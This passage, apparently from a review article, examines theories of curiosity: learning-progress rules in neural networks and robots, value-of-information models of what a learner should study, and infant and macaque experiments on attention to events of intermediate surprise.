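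Twomey and Westermann had the network compute this product for every drawing it had not yet used and pick the one with the highest value. They compared this with three other ways of choosing. To test how well the network had learned the category, they then showed it a new, average animal and two extreme ones, and measured the share of its errors that came from the extreme ones. A share close to 1 means strong learning, because a network that has learned the average animal well makes most of its errors on the extreme ones.

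| How the order of drawings was chosen | Median share of error on the extreme animals |
|---|---|
| By the network: largest expected change in its connections | 0.97 |
| By the network: largest difference from the previous drawing | 0.91 |
| By the network: largest mismatch | 0.77 |
| By the network: greatest readiness to change | 0.75 |
| By the researchers: largest average difference between successive drawings | 0.99 |
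| At random | 0.83 |
| By the researchers: medium average difference | 0.79 |
| By the researchers: smallest average difference | 0.76 |

In 24 runs, the network that maximised its own learning produced only four of the 40,320 possible orders of the drawings. Twomey and Westermann ranked all the orders by the average difference between successive drawings, which gave 281 levels of complexity. The network's orders fell between the 34th and 50th levels from the most complex. They call this intermediate, though it is well towards the complex end.

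Individual steps were often extreme. The network always began with the largest jump available. In 18 of the 24 runs, it then took the smallest available, then a middling one, and then the largest at every later step. Averaging over the whole session would make the network appear to prefer moderate complexity, although it showed that preference at only one step. Averaging infants' choices over a session could mislead experimenters in the same way.

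The network learned best from the order with the largest differences, and the medium orders set by the researchers gave worse results than random ones, so moderate complexity was not what made it learn well. The network's own choices worked well because they suited what it had learned so far, but they still did slightly worse than the best fixed order.

The rule measures how much the network is about to change, and a change need not be an improvement. For a pixel that turns black or white at random, the network's best output is 0.5, so the mismatch is always 0.5 and the product is 0.125, which is close to the maximum. The network would therefore keep choosing the noisy television. This experiment could not reveal that weakness because the network saw each drawing only once, and every drawing belonged to a category it could learn.

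### Can a learner measure its own progress?

A learner can mistake luck for progress. If the learner in the three-game example compares its last 20 guesses with the 20 before, its score at the random game will rise by chance by 15 points or more about one time in five, which matches or exceeds the real gain at the learnable game. Comparing sets of 100 guesses reduces this to about one time in fifty, but by then the learner has made 200 guesses at a game it cannot learn. Counting falls in performance as progress too, as Chartouny and colleagues recommend, doubles the number of false alarms.

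Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, reduce the noise with a second network that learns to estimate how large the model's errors were in each kind of situation before the model's latest update. The agent's reward is this estimate minus the model's current error. For a screen of static, the two are equal on average, so the reward averages zero. Their agents explored more of a three-dimensional maze than rival agents and scored higher on Atari games.

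They also prove, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, that the reward is at least proportional to the information gained and is zero when there is none. They call this relationship monotone, but a lower bound doesn't guarantee that, because the less informative of two observations could still earn the larger reward.

A learner that follows its own progress must also choose how far back to look. Schmidhuber's program compared its estimates just before and just after a single experience. Oudeyer and colleagues objected that this is sensitive to chance and suits only programs that learn slowly, because one that memorises an example at first sight makes all its progress in a single step. They averaged about 25 errors and compared the result with the same average 15 attempts earlier. A longer comparison is steadier, but a pupil who judged her progress over a whole term would go on practising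 for weeks after she had stopped improving.

No window for measuring progress helps if learning doesn't show up in the error for a time. Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026), in *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, point out that a network's error can stay flat for a long period and then drop suddenly. A learner following the progress rule would give up during the flat period, before the drop. Their alternative checks whether an example pushes the network's connections in a direction in which they have been moving for some time. Random examples push in all directions, so their effects largely cancel out. This would also deal with the random pixel in Twomey and Westermann's model, where the changes are large but keep reversing.

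Blad and his co-authors tested the measure on a network that learned to label images in four groups. When some groups had random labels, a rule that favoured errors made the network spend most of its time on the noisiest group, while their rule divided the time almost evenly. When all the labels were learnable but some groups were harder, their rule trained the network first on the groups where it was improving fastest. Yet on this simple task, the network learned no faster overall than one that picked images at random.

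A more basic difficulty is that a learner has to spend time on an activity before it can tell whether it is making progress. The usual solution is to choose an activity at random now and then, which is how the robot with the toy collected examples of the sounds it was neglecting. Some programs also estimate progress from similar activities, much as a person who learned Spanish quickly might expect to do well at Italian. A learner guided by Berlyne's conflict between answers, or by Metcalfe's feeling that an answer is close, needs no such trial period.

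All of this assumes that the learner already has activities to choose from. Ten and colleagues note that Lopes and Oudeyer also assume this when they argue that following progress is close to optimal under certain conditions. The AIBO divided its activities ever more finely, but the researchers had supplied the toys and the movements. A child, by contrast, invents games and changes the rules when she gets bored. Taking up a new activity can even look like a loss, because it can lower the learner's average competence. If a learner has 90 per cent competence at each of four tasks and takes up a fifth at 10 per cent, its average falls to 74 per cent. The progress rule can keep the learner practising the fifth task once its score begins to rise, but it doesn't explain how the learner came to think of that task.

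## The view that the best target depends on the value of information

Normative theories of curiosity are about what a learner with limited time ought to study. A medical student with an anatomy exam on Friday should study anatomy even if she is improving faster at chess. A learner that follows its own progress would choose chess, because it treats five percentage points gained at one activity as equal to five gained at any other. In normative theories, intermediate complexity may be the best target or a poor one, depending on what the learner will need and how quickly she can learn it.

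### What a learner should maximise

Dubey and Griffiths, in *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*, imagine an agent surrounded by stimuli, some of which it will meet again. If it responds correctly when it does, it earns a reward. It can't learn every response, so it has to choose. They define the value of its knowledge as a sum over all n stimuli:

V = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ

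Here p is the probability that a stimulus will turn up, called "need", and c is confidence, the agent's own estimate of its chance of responding correctly. V is therefore the chance that it will get the next stimulus right. Suppose a traveller expects to meet three foreign words with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and her confidence in them is 0.9, 0.5 and 0. Then V is 0.63 + 0.10 + 0 = 0.73. Raising her confidence in the most common word by 0.1 would add 0.07 to V, while the same increase for the rarest word would add only 0.01.

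The agent should look next at whichever stimulus would raise V most. Dubey and Griffiths propose that curiosity is how people approximate this rule. They define curiosity more broadly than usual, counting any search for information, whether or not the person expects to benefit from it.

In their example, someone living in San Francisco is curious about the local weather and indifferent to the weather in Kakamega, a town in Kenya. Suppose her confidence is 0.6 for San Francisco and 0 for Kakamega, her needs are 0.5 and 0.001, and one look at a forecast closes the same share of either gap in confidence. The gain from looking is then proportional to need times the gap, which is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for San Francisco and 0.001 × 1 = 0.001 for Kakamega. If she takes a job in Kakamega and the needs swap, these values become 0.0004 for San Francisco and 0.5 for Kakamega. Her knowledge hasn't changed,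 so a theory based only on how much she knows could not predict that her curiosity would switch.

*Metacognitive Control and Optimal Learning* (Son and Sethi, 2006) considers a student who divides her time between topics to get the best total score on a test. The score is a sum of the same form, S = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₙbₙ, where w is a topic's importance and b is her competence in it. If importance is the chance that a topic will come up, S and V have the same weights, but b is how well she would actually do and c is how well she thinks she would do.

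Lopes and Oudeyer's learner tries to model an unknown function f*, such as the way a robot's hand moves in response to its motors. Ten and colleagues write the fit of its model as

G = −∫ δ(f*(x), f̂(x)) dx

where f̂(x) is the model's prediction for the input x, and δ is the distance between the prediction and the truth. G adds up the errors over all possible inputs, so a perfect model has a G of zero. Unlike V and S, it gives every input the same weight. The best observation is the one that would raise G most. The learner can't calculate this in advance, because it would need to know f* already, so Lopes and Oudeyer have it follow learning progress instead.

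The learner's goal can change which observation is best, even if its knowledge stays the same. Lopes and Montesano (2014), in *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, distinguish learning a whole function from finding one value of it, such as its maximum. A robot mapping air pollution across a city should visit districts where its estimates are uncertain. If it only needs to find the most polluted district, it can skip any whose exact pollution level is uncertain but certainly lower than one it has already measured.

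### When the newest item is best and when the middle is

Dubey and Griffiths assume that confidence grows along an exponential curve, c = 1 − e^(−γh), where h is the number of past encounters and γ is the learning rate. Multiplying its slope, γ(1 − c), by need gives the gain in V from a little more exposure:

gain = p × γ × (1 − c)

If need and learning rate are the same for every stimulus, the gain is largest at c = 0 and falls linearly as confidence grows, so the newest item is always the best choice and there is no inverted U.

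Now suppose that the agent tends to meet the same things again, so that need is proportional to past exposure. Rearranging the learning curve gives h = −ln(1 − c)/γ. Putting this in place of p cancels the learning rate and leaves

gain ∝ −(1 − c) ln(1 − c)

The gain is zero when confidence, c, is zero, because the agent will never need something it has never met. It is also zero at full confidence, where nothing remains to learn. The slope of the gain with respect to c is ln(1 − c) + 1, which reaches zero when 1 − c = 1/e. The gain therefore peaks at a confidence of 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, after 1/γ encounters.

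If learning follows an S-shaped curve with slope proportional to b(1 − b), the immediate gain from study peaks at b = 1/2, even when need is equal. A student whose topics are equally important therefore gains most, at that moment, from the one she half knows. The table compares the three cases. Its columns use different units, so values can be compared only within a column.

| Confidence or competence | Exponential curve, equal need: 1 − c | Exponential curve, need grows with exposure: −(1 − c) ln(1 − c) | S-shaped curve, equal need: b(1 − b) |
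|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

Dubey and Griffiths point out that their curve for growing need resembles Loewenstein's information gap, which they write as −c ln c. Both curves are inverted Us. In this form, Loewenstein's peaks at a confidence of 1/e, or 0.37, while P(1 − P), the formula that Kang and colleagues used, peaks at 0.5. An experiment could in principle distinguish the three curves by finding the peak, but they are very flat near the top. On Dubey and Griffiths's curve, the gain at a confidence of 0.5 is still 94 per cent of the maximum, so ratings of curiosity would have to be very precise to show where the peak is.

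Dubey and Griffiths also write that their qualitative predictions hold for any learning curve that keeps rising. Ten and colleagues object that the shape of the curve matters, and the last column of the table supports them. With an S-shaped curve, which also keeps rising, the newest item is the worst choice when need is equal. The prediction that the newest item is best requires diminishing returns, meaning that each encounter adds less confidence than the one before.

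### Between the two extremes

Dubey and Griffiths acknowledge that equal need for everything and need strictly proportional to exposure are extremes. Most environments probably lie in between, because people sometimes need things they have never encountered. To cover these cases, let need be proportional to a + h, where a is the need for a new stimulus, measured in encounters. The gain is then proportional to (a + h)e^(−γh), which peaks after 1/γ − a encounters.

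With a learning rate of 0.1 and no need for new things (a = 0), the peak comes after ten encounters, at a confidence of 0.63. If a is 5, the peak comes after five encounters, at a confidence of 0.39. If a is 10 or more, there is no peak, and the agent should always prefer the stimulus it has encountered least. So the inverted U can disappear well before all stimuli are equally needed.

Whether an agent shows an inverted U also depends on how fast it learns. The counting model from the Goldilocks experiments starts as if it had already seen each outcome once, which corresponds to a = 1. An agent that estimated need in this way would show an inverted U for material it learned slowly. But if a single encounter raised its confidence to 0.63 or higher, it would prefer whatever was newest. This suggests the inverted U should be easier to find with, say, a new alphabet than with facts that people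 learn at once.

If need is proportional to exposure, the same theory also predicts that an agent will move from easy to harder material as it gains experience. Among stimuli that the agent has met equally often, the gain is largest for those with a learning rate of 1/h, where h is the number of encounters with each. This rate is 0.5 after two encounters and 0.1 after ten. Oudeyer's robots made a similar move, but this agent does so without keeping a record of its progress.

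Past exposure is a guide to what a learner will need only if the encounters came from the environment, and a curious learner arranges some of them herself. Suppose a reader comes across two unfamiliar words twice each in the newspaper, then looks up one of them twice more. She is still equally likely to need either word, so she now has more to gain from the one she didn't look up. But if she counted every encounter as a sign of need, the formula with a learning rate of 0.1 would give 0.27 for the word she looked up and 0.16 for the other, and she would return to the first word. To avoid this mistake, she has to distinguish the encounters she sought out from those she didn't.

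### The best next step and the best plan

All these formulas give the gain from the next moment of study. A student with a fixed number of hours wants the best total at the end, and always choosing the largest immediate gain may not produce it. Son and Sethi found that when returns diminish, the best plan gives more time to the items the student knows least. When learning curves are S-shaped, the best plan varies with the time available "in complex and surprising ways".

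For example, a student's competence might be 50 per cent in history and 10 per cent in chemistry. The subjects are equally important, and her competence b in each rises at a rate of b(1 − b) per hour. At first, she improves faster in history, at 25 percentage points per hour compared with 9 in chemistry.

| Time available | Best plan | Final scores, history and chemistry | Final scores if she always studies the subject that is improving faster |
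|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 2 hours of history | 88% and 10% | 88% and 10% |
| 4 hours | 0.9 hours of history, 3.1 of chemistry | 71% and 71% | 90% and 40% |

With two hours, she should study only history, which she half knows, but with four she should spend most of the time on chemistry, which she barely knows, because she can get through the slow start and benefit from the steep part of the curve. The best plan changes abruptly from all history to almost all chemistry at about 2.2 hours. If she had four hours and always chose the subject with the larger immediate gain, her average would be 65 per cent instead of 71. A preference for half-known material can therefore be best in the short term but lead to a worse result over a longer period.

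Ten and colleagues cite Lopes and Oudeyer's argument that always taking the largest immediate gain is close to optimal when returns diminish, and Lopes and Montesano make the same point about active learning in general. This complicates defending the inverted U as optimal. If all tasks are equally important and returns diminish, the strategy is guaranteed to be close to optimal but produces no inverted U. S-shaped curves do produce one, but because their returns increase at first, the guarantee no longer applies. A learner can have both the guarantee and the inverted U only when need grows with exposure. Lopes and Oudeyer also found that a version of the strategy with some random choices works well under weaker assumptions.

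A complete plan would also have to account for the resources that learning uses. The robot in Lopes and Montesano's survey uses energy to travel and take measurements, so the most informative location may not be worth the journey. They describe the general problem of getting the best model with the fewest resources as intractable. Students face a milder version of this problem when changing subjects means finding another book and remembering where they left off.

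### When to stop looking

An infant looking at a picture has the simpler decision of whether to keep looking at it or look at something else. Under a rule based on expected information gain, she keeps looking as long as she expects to learn more from another glimpse than from looking elsewhere.

Suppose she is estimating the length of a toy from blurred glimpses. Her uncertainty about the length and the errors in her glimpses both follow bell curves, and at the start they have the same variance. After n glimpses, the expected gain from the next one is

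½ log₂((n + 2)/(n + 1)) bits

The first glimpse offers 0.50 bits, the second 0.29, the third 0.21 and the tenth 0.07. If the rest of the room offers 0.1 bits per glimpse, she looks away after six glimpses. A new toy of unknown length would offer 0.50 bits again, so her interest would recover. The rule therefore predicts that attention to a repeated object declines steadily and returns when the object changes, with no peak at partial familiarity.

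There is no peak because the blur in her glimpses is constant. The uncertainty that would remain if she knew the length therefore stays the same, while the entropy of the next glimpse can only shrink as her predictions improve. The same is true, on average, of any fixed quantity that a learner observes repeatedly and independently, such as the bias of a coin. Under this rule, an infant choosing between two equally complicated toys should prefer the new one from the start, whereas Hunter and Ames expected an early preference for the familiar one.

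Expected information gain can rise before it falls if the learner cares about a question that no single observation can answer. Suppose someone wants to know whether two strangers voted for the same candidate in a two-way election, and she considers each vote a coin toss. Learning one vote leaves the chance of agreement at 50 per cent, so it gives her no information about the question. Learning the other vote then answers it, which gives her one bit. Her expected gain from the next observation is therefore 0 bits before she knows either vote, 1 bit when she knows one, and 0 bits when she knows both.

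But if she followed the rule, she would never get there, because the first vote offers no gain and she would leave before learning it. She would have to look two steps ahead. The same holds for a child who wants to read a sign. She gets very little information from a single letter, but she can't read the sign without learning letters. Material with prerequisites like these may well have an S-shaped learning curve, and a learner who considers only the next step will undervalue the early steps.

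Information gain also doesn't measure usefulness. One bit of information about the length of a toy counts as much as one bit about which berries are poisonous. To rank them by usefulness, a learner would have to weight each bit by something like what Dubey and Griffiths call "need".

### Is the inverted U a by-product?

Ten and colleagues argue that all these theories describe learners who try to gain as much knowledge as possible in limited time. They call this gain learning progress. V, S and G measure knowledge differently, but under each, the learner should choose the task with the largest gain. If the gain is largest at intermediate knowledge, the learner's choices form an inverted U. Ten and colleagues call the inverted U an "epiphenomenon", a side effect of seeking the largest gain. Psychological signals such as Berlyne's conflict and Metcalfe's feeling of knowing would then be shortcuts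 for finding large gains.

The argument works well for the normative theories. Dubey and Griffiths did not consider S-shaped curves with equal need, and Son and Sethi did not consider need that grows with exposure. But each model gives the other's result under the other's assumptions, so they don't disagree about when an inverted U is optimal. The assumptions can also be combined. For a student who starts at 1 per cent competence on an S-shaped curve, making need proportional to study time moves the peak from 50 per cent competence to about 60 per cent.

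"Maximising knowledge" still covers several aims. As Ten and colleagues note, a learner who weights tasks by need will acquire different skills from one who weights them by importance, and a learner who weights all tasks equally will acquire the broadest set. These aims share only the rule that a learner should choose whatever adds most to its total, which can be defined in almost any way.

The case for the psychological signals is weaker, and Ten and colleagues present it as speculation. They cite studies in which curiosity improved people's memory, but those studies don't show that people were most curious where they had most to gain. Showing that would require comparing what people learned from the questions they chose with what they would have learned from the others.

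Some cases fit this view. A person with a name on the tip of her tongue needs only one reminder, so she gains a lot for a few seconds' effort, and her strong curiosity makes sense. The person who is wrongly sure that Mercury is the hottest planet fits less easily, because none of the signals prompts her to check. V also leaves out what she would gain by checking, because it depends on her own confidence. S would include that gain, because it uses her actual competence, but she can't know her S.

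To predict where curiosity should peak, a researcher needs to know the learning curve for the material, how likely the learner thinks she is to need it, and sometimes how much time she has. Ten and colleagues observe that the normative theorists work out what follows from such assumptions but make no testable claims about whether the assumptions are true. The exponential and S-shaped curves are mathematically convenient, but the learning of real material may follow neither.

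Reading the answer to a trivia question once is often enough to learn it, so confidence jumps from its current level almost to 1. The gain is then close to p(1 − c), where p is the probability of needing the answer and c is current confidence. If every answer is equally likely to be needed, this gain falls steadily as confidence rises, with no peak in the middle. A normative theorist who wants to explain an inverted U in trivia experiments must therefore suppose that people expect to need answers on familiar subjects more often. That is plausible, since someone who half knows the rules of cricket probably has friends who watch it. Researchers can check by asking people how often they expect to need the answers.

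A theory that can predict either a peak or no peak can still be tested if researchers measure the learning curve separately from the curiosity ratings they want to explain. They can do this by having people study for fixed times and then testing them. If they inferred the curve from the ratings instead, the theory could fit any result, in the same way that Hunter and Ames's theory could. Researchers can also control need by telling people what a later test will cover, and Dubey and Griffiths varied need in experiments with adults. If returns diminish and every item is equally likely to come up, a peak at intermediate confidence counts against the theory.

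It would not be a decisive refutation, because people might not believe the instructions, or might keep a lifelong habit of treating familiar things as useful. A better test is to change the need for some items and see whether curiosity moves in the predicted direction and by roughly the predicted amount. Ten and colleagues consider the flexibility of normative theories an advantage, because it lets researchers make predictions for situations nobody has tried. That is true as long as researchers fix the curve and the needs before looking at the results.

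Dubey and Griffiths say that only their account predicts both that curiosity peaks in the middle when need follows exposure and that it favors novelty when need doesn't. The information-gap formula, attention × entropy, can predict both too, because its peak disappears if attention is constant, as it might be when every question is equally important. Testing the effect of changing need could therefore provide evidence against a fixed preference for the middle, or against P(1 − P), but it would not distinguish the value-of-knowledge account from the information-gap account.

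To tell those two accounts apart, an experimenter could vary how much people can learn while keeping importance and uncertainty the same. For example, people could choose between a game with a hidden rule and a random game, with equal prizes and even odds at the start. On the information-gap account, the two games should be equally interesting. A learner who maximises V should choose the game with the rule, if she can tell which one it is.

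## Do infants and monkeys attend most to events of intermediate surprise?

Infants cannot rate their curiosity, so researchers infer it from where infants look and for how long. Kidd and colleagues compared infants' looking with the surprisal their counting model assigned to each event, and these experiments are still the main evidence for the Goldilocks effect. Later studies extended the result to sounds and to monkeys, or tested whether infants respond to something other than surprisal.

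### The toy behind the screen

In the first experiment, 42 infants aged seven and eight months sat on a parent's lap in front of an eye tracker. The parent wore headphones and a visor to avoid influencing the baby. On each trial, a patterned screen rose and fell repeatedly, sometimes revealing a toy and sometimes an empty space. The toy was always there the first time. After that, it appeared with a probability the researchers had set for the trial, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. The trial ended when the infant looked away for more than a second, and the researchers recorded the event at which this happened.

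The model starts as if it had already seen each outcome once, so its probability for the next outcome is

p = (times the outcome has occurred + 1) / (number of reveals + 2)

After four toys in a row, a fifth toy has a probability of 5/6 and a surprisal of 0.26 bits, while an empty space has a probability of 1/6 and a surprisal of 2.58 bits. The last column of the table shows how far each event shifts the model's expectations.

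| Reveals so far | Next event | Surprisal | Probability of that event before and after it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy in 4 of 4 | Toy | 0.26 bits | 83%, then 86% |
| Toy in 4 of 4 | Empty space | 2.58 bits | 17%, then 29% |
| Toy in 4 of 10 | Toy | 1.26 bits | 42%, then 46% |
| Toy in 10 of 10 | Empty space | 3.58 bits | 8%, then 15% |

Infants were least likely to look away from events of about 1.25 bits, like the one in the third row. They were more likely to look away from events that were more predictable or more surprising. This U-shaped pattern did not depend much on the strength of the model's starting assumptions.

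Boredom could have produced the same curve. Extreme surprisals occur only after several reveals, because the model needs time to build strong expectations. If infants watched the first few events regardless of how surprising they were and got bored later, they would seem to avoid the extremes. Kidd and colleagues therefore used survival analysis, which compares infants who are still watching at the same point in a trial.

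The U-shaped pattern remained after this check, but it was shallow. Each unit of squared surprisal, on a standardised scale, multiplied the rate of looking away by 1.05. If infants looked away at 10 per cent of average events, one unit would raise that to 10.5 per cent. The result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

The second experiment gave stronger results. Thirty infants watched three boxes, each with its own toy that sometimes popped up. The 32 sequences ranged from monotonous to irregular. This time each unit multiplied the rate by 1.31. The curve was lopsided, with infants looking away more readily at the predictable end.

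Kidd and colleagues also tried a transitional model, which counts how often each toy follows each of the others. After the sequence ABABAB, the simple model gives another A a probability of 4/9, or 1.17 bits, because it ignores order. The transitional model counts only what has followed B, so it gives A a probability of 3/5, or 0.74 bits. The multiplier rose to 1.43 when the researchers used surprisal from the transitional model. When they entered both kinds of surprisal into one analysis, only the transitional kind predicted when infants looked away. The two are closely correlated, though, so it is hard to interpret why the simple kind did not.

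These figures exclude more than a fifth of trials because the eye tracker lost sight of the infant's eyes. The researchers also discarded trials in which the infant watched fewer than four events, so the results cover only displays that held the infant's interest for a few seconds.

Infants' responses to very surprising events best distinguish the rival theories, because almost all of the theories predict that infants will leave a display they can fully predict. In the single-box experiment, an outcome with probability p after n reveals raises the model's probability for that outcome by (1 − p)/(n + 3), so at any given point in a trial, the less probable outcome changes the model more. If infants stayed for the events that most changed their expectations, they should have stayed for an empty space after ten toys, but they tended to leave at such events. Kidd and colleagues suggest that rare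 events take more effort to encode or are a sign that the sequence will be hard to learn.

The low point of the curve also fits those theories poorly. With only two possible outcomes, an event of 1.25 bits usually belongs to a sequence that looks close to random. If five of ten reveals have shown a toy, another toy raises the model's estimate of the chance of a toy only from 50 to 54 per cent. So infants were fairly willing to watch something like a noisy television, at least for the minute that a trial could last.

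### Sounds, and one infant at a time

*The Goldilocks Effect in Infant Auditory Attention* (Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin, 2014) repeated the test with sounds. Thirty-four infants heard sequences of up to three different sounds, such as a door closing, a flute note and a train whistle. A box on the screen opened with each sound and showed the same toy throughout a trial, so only the sounds could explain when an infant looked away. Infants again attended longest to sounds of intermediate surprisal, and their attention depended most on how often one sound had followed another.

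The researchers discarded 41 per cent of all trials because the infant abandoned them before the fourth sound. After other exclusions, they analysed an average of 11.5 of the 32 sequences per infant. Including trials with three sounds did not change the pattern. Kidd and colleagues took these early departures as a sign that infants have a strong urge to look for information elsewhere, which a theory based on the surprisal of the current event does not explain.

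The average curve can also be U-shaped when no individual infant's curve is. If one infant looks away from 30 per cent of simple events, 10 per cent of middling ones and 5 per cent of complex ones, and another looks away from 5, 10 and 30 per cent, their average is 17.5, 10 and 17.5 per cent. That is a U, although one infant prefers complex events and the other prefers simple ones. To rule this out, Piantadosi, Kidd and Aslin reanalysed the three-box data in *Rich analysis and rational models*. They fitted a separate curve to each infant, allowing it to rise, fall, stay flat or bend, and found the U within individual infants.

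They also gave the model a memory that fades. In the original version, every past event counts fully. In the new one, an event i places back counts as (i + 1)^(−λ), so a larger λ means faster forgetting. With λ = 1, the latest event counts as a half and the one before it as a third. The model fit the infants' looking best with a λ of about 4 and a starting count of about 0.1 for each toy instead of 1. At that λ, even the latest event counts as only about a sixteenth.

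This changes what "intermediate" means in bits. After twenty appearances of one toy, the original model assigns 0.13 bits of surprise to another appearance of that toy and 4.5 bits to a different one. With the fitted values, the same toy still has about 1.07 bits and a different one 1.93, because the model has forgotten most of the run. No event can then be very predictable or very surprising, so the whole U has to fit between roughly 1 and 2 bits. The preferred value of 1.25 bits therefore depends on assuming a learner with perfect memory, and there is no reason to expect the same number with another model or display.

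### Monkeys watching boxes

Wu, Blanchard and colleagues (2022), in *Macaques preferentially attend to intermediately surprising information*, showed a similar display to five male rhesus macaques. Coloured shapes popped out of three boxes in 80 sequences. The monkeys received a drop of water every 1.5 seconds, whatever appeared and wherever they looked. Wu and colleagues measured how quickly a monkey looked at a shape after it appeared, when it looked away from the screen, and whether it was looking at a box before the shape inside first came out.

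They calculated surprisal both from simple counts and from transitions, as in the infant study. They then checked whether each pattern held after controlling for other influences, such as whether a shape had just appeared and how far away the next one was.

| Measure | Surprisal from simple counts | Surprisal from transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken to look at a shape | U, with or without controls | Shallow U, mostly flat with controls |
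| Looking away from the screen | U, with or without controls | U, gone with controls |
| Looking at a box before its first shape | Falls steadily as surprisal rises | Falls steadily as surprisal rises |

All five monkeys were quickest to look at moderately surprising shapes. They were slower to look at highly predictable ones, even though they should have known where to look, which suggests that their attention had wandered. The third measure showed no preference for moderate surprise. The monkeys watched an unopened box more when it was more likely to open.

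The evidence for a U in looking away is weaker than the table makes it seem. A statistical test for a U checks whether a curve bends upwards, but a curve that falls and then levels off also bends upwards. After controls, the evidence that the monkeys looked away less often as surprisal rose (p = 0.000002) was much stronger than the evidence for the bend (p = 0.04). Wu and colleagues argue for a real U, partly because their fitted curves keep the shape after controls. But the study had only five monkeys and the p-value for the bend is close to the significance threshold, so a replication would be reassuring.

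Infants and monkeys also differed in that surprisal based on transitions better predicted infants' behaviour, while surprisal based on simple counts better predicted monkeys'. Wu and colleagues warn against treating this as a difference between species, because these monkeys had spent much of their lives on tasks in which they had to track how often each option led to a reward. But if researchers count a result with either kind of surprisal as support for the Goldilocks effect, they have two chances to find it in each new experiment.

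### Looking longer when there is more to learn

None of these experiments set out to separate surprise from learning. *Infants tailor their attention to maximize learning* (Poli, Serino and colleagues, 2020) used an ideal learner to calculate both. Infants' looking depended on how surprising an event was, how predictable the environment was overall and how much progress the ideal learner was making in working out its structure. Learning progress helped to explain how long infants stayed with a sequence, which surprise alone would not capture.

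de Boer and colleagues, whose team includes several of the same researchers, describe the task. A shape appeared in the middle of the screen, vanished and reappeared in one of four corners. In some sequences it always went to the same corner. In others it favoured one corner 80 or 60 per cent of the time, and chose among the other three at random on the remaining trials. A sequence had up to 15 trials and stopped early if the infant looked away for more than a second.

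This design can separate surprisal from information gain, because a more surprising event can change the learner's predictions less. The first event in a sequence, as in the earlier example, has a surprisal of 2 bits and shifts the learner's predictions by about 0.08 bits. Suppose that after ten trials the shape has appeared in the four corners six, two, one and one times. If it next appears in one of the corners where it has appeared once, the event has a surprisal of 2.8 bits under a counting model, but the model's predictions shift by less than 0.02 bits, under a quarter of the shift after the first event.

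De Boer and colleagues describe information gain as the strongest predictor of looking in the 2020 study. Infants looked longer at events from which they could learn more, and tended to look away when a sequence had nothing new to learn. Surprise and predictability had smaller effects. De Boer and colleagues then repeated the analysis with a larger group that included the original infants. Information gain again predicted longer looks (p = 0.002), but surprise did not (p = 0.37). Infants also looked longer in less predictable sequences, which the earlier study had not found. They looked at the shape 180 milliseconds sooner when it went to its usual corner, so they had evidently learned something about where it would go.

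These results favour learning over surprise as the explanation, though less decisively than they seem to. De Boer and colleagues tested for a linear relationship between surprise and looking time. If infants preferred intermediate surprise, looking time would rise and then fall, and a straight line fitted to it could be almost flat, so their null result for surprise is compatible with a Goldilocks effect. Kidd and colleagues still found a U-shaped pattern after allowing for the model's remaining uncertainty about the true probabilities, which is related to how much an infant still has to learn, but they did not test information gain itself. A fairer test would include both squared surprisal and information gain in one analysis of the same looks.

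The ideal learner's information gain also differs from progress as Oudeyer's robots measured it, because this task provides no evidence that infants keep records of their own errors. They may simply look longer when an event makes them revise their expectations.

### Steady decline in the RANCH experiments

The strongest evidence against a peak in attention at intermediate surprise comes from experiments built around a model called RANCH (Rational Action, Noisy Choice for Habituation). Habituation is the loss of interest in something that keeps reappearing. In the model, a viewer repeatedly decides whether to take another glimpse, based on how much information they expect to gain.

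The model passes a picture through an image-recognition network and reduces the result to three numbers. Each glimpse gives the model these numbers with random error added, as a blurred view would, and the model uses the glimpses to update its beliefs about what this kind of picture looks like. The model is more likely to keep looking when the gain from another glimpse is larger relative to the fixed gain from looking at the rest of the room. The number of glimpses it takes represents looking time.

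In the exposure experiment, 103 infants aged seven to ten months watched cartoon animals at home over a video link. Each infant saw the same animal up to nine times, for five seconds each time, and then saw either that animal or a new one for as long as she wanted. If infants prefer something they have partly encoded, they should have looked longer at the old animal after one or two exposures and longer at the new one after more. In a parallel experiment, 470 adults clicked through similar sequences at their own pace.

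Interest in the familiar animal fell steadily with exposure. After eight or nine exposures, infants clearly looked longer at a new animal, but neither they nor the adults ever looked longer at the familiar one. The experimenters tested for a bend in the curve and found none.

They also replaced expected information gain in the model with either surprisal or how much the latest glimpse had changed the model's beliefs. The belief-change version fitted about as well as the original. The surprisal version fitted worst for both infants and adults, mainly because it mispredicted looks at familiar animals. Removing the blur or the learning from the model also gave poor fits. The model that best fitted infants had noisier vision than the one that best fitted adults, consistent with what is known about infant eyesight.

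A second set of experiments tested whether RANCH could predict something new. Infants grew used to one animal, then saw the same animal facing the other way, a different animal, two copies of the original animal, or a fruit or vegetable. Across 123 infants, interest recovered most when they saw a fruit or vegetable or two copies of the animal, and hardly at all when the animal only faced the other way. With its settings fixed in advance, RANCH accounted for 66 per cent of the variation in infants' average looking times. It underestimated how strongly they would respond to a change in the number of animals, probably because it represents only one object at a time.

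The exposure experiment counts against Hunter and Ames's theory, which is about this kind of repeated viewing. It bears less on Kidd's results, because a cartoon animal walking on the spot offers no uncertain next event and is unlikely to overwhelm an eight-month-old. On the Goldilocks account, both the old and the new animal could be simpler than infants prefer, in which case infants should choose the new one because it is more complex. The account would in that case predict a steady loss of interest for most of the session. The experiment does not test the surprising end of the curve.

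RANCH's designers worked out that the Goldilocks account could predict a preference for the new animal, the old one or neither, depending on how surprising the animals were at the start. They assumed the case that gives a preference for novelty. Even then, the account implies that the preference should weaken again once a new animal becomes too surprising, and they saw no sign of that within nine exposures. But nobody measured how surprising the animals were to these infants at the start, so the earlier problem of circularity applies here too.

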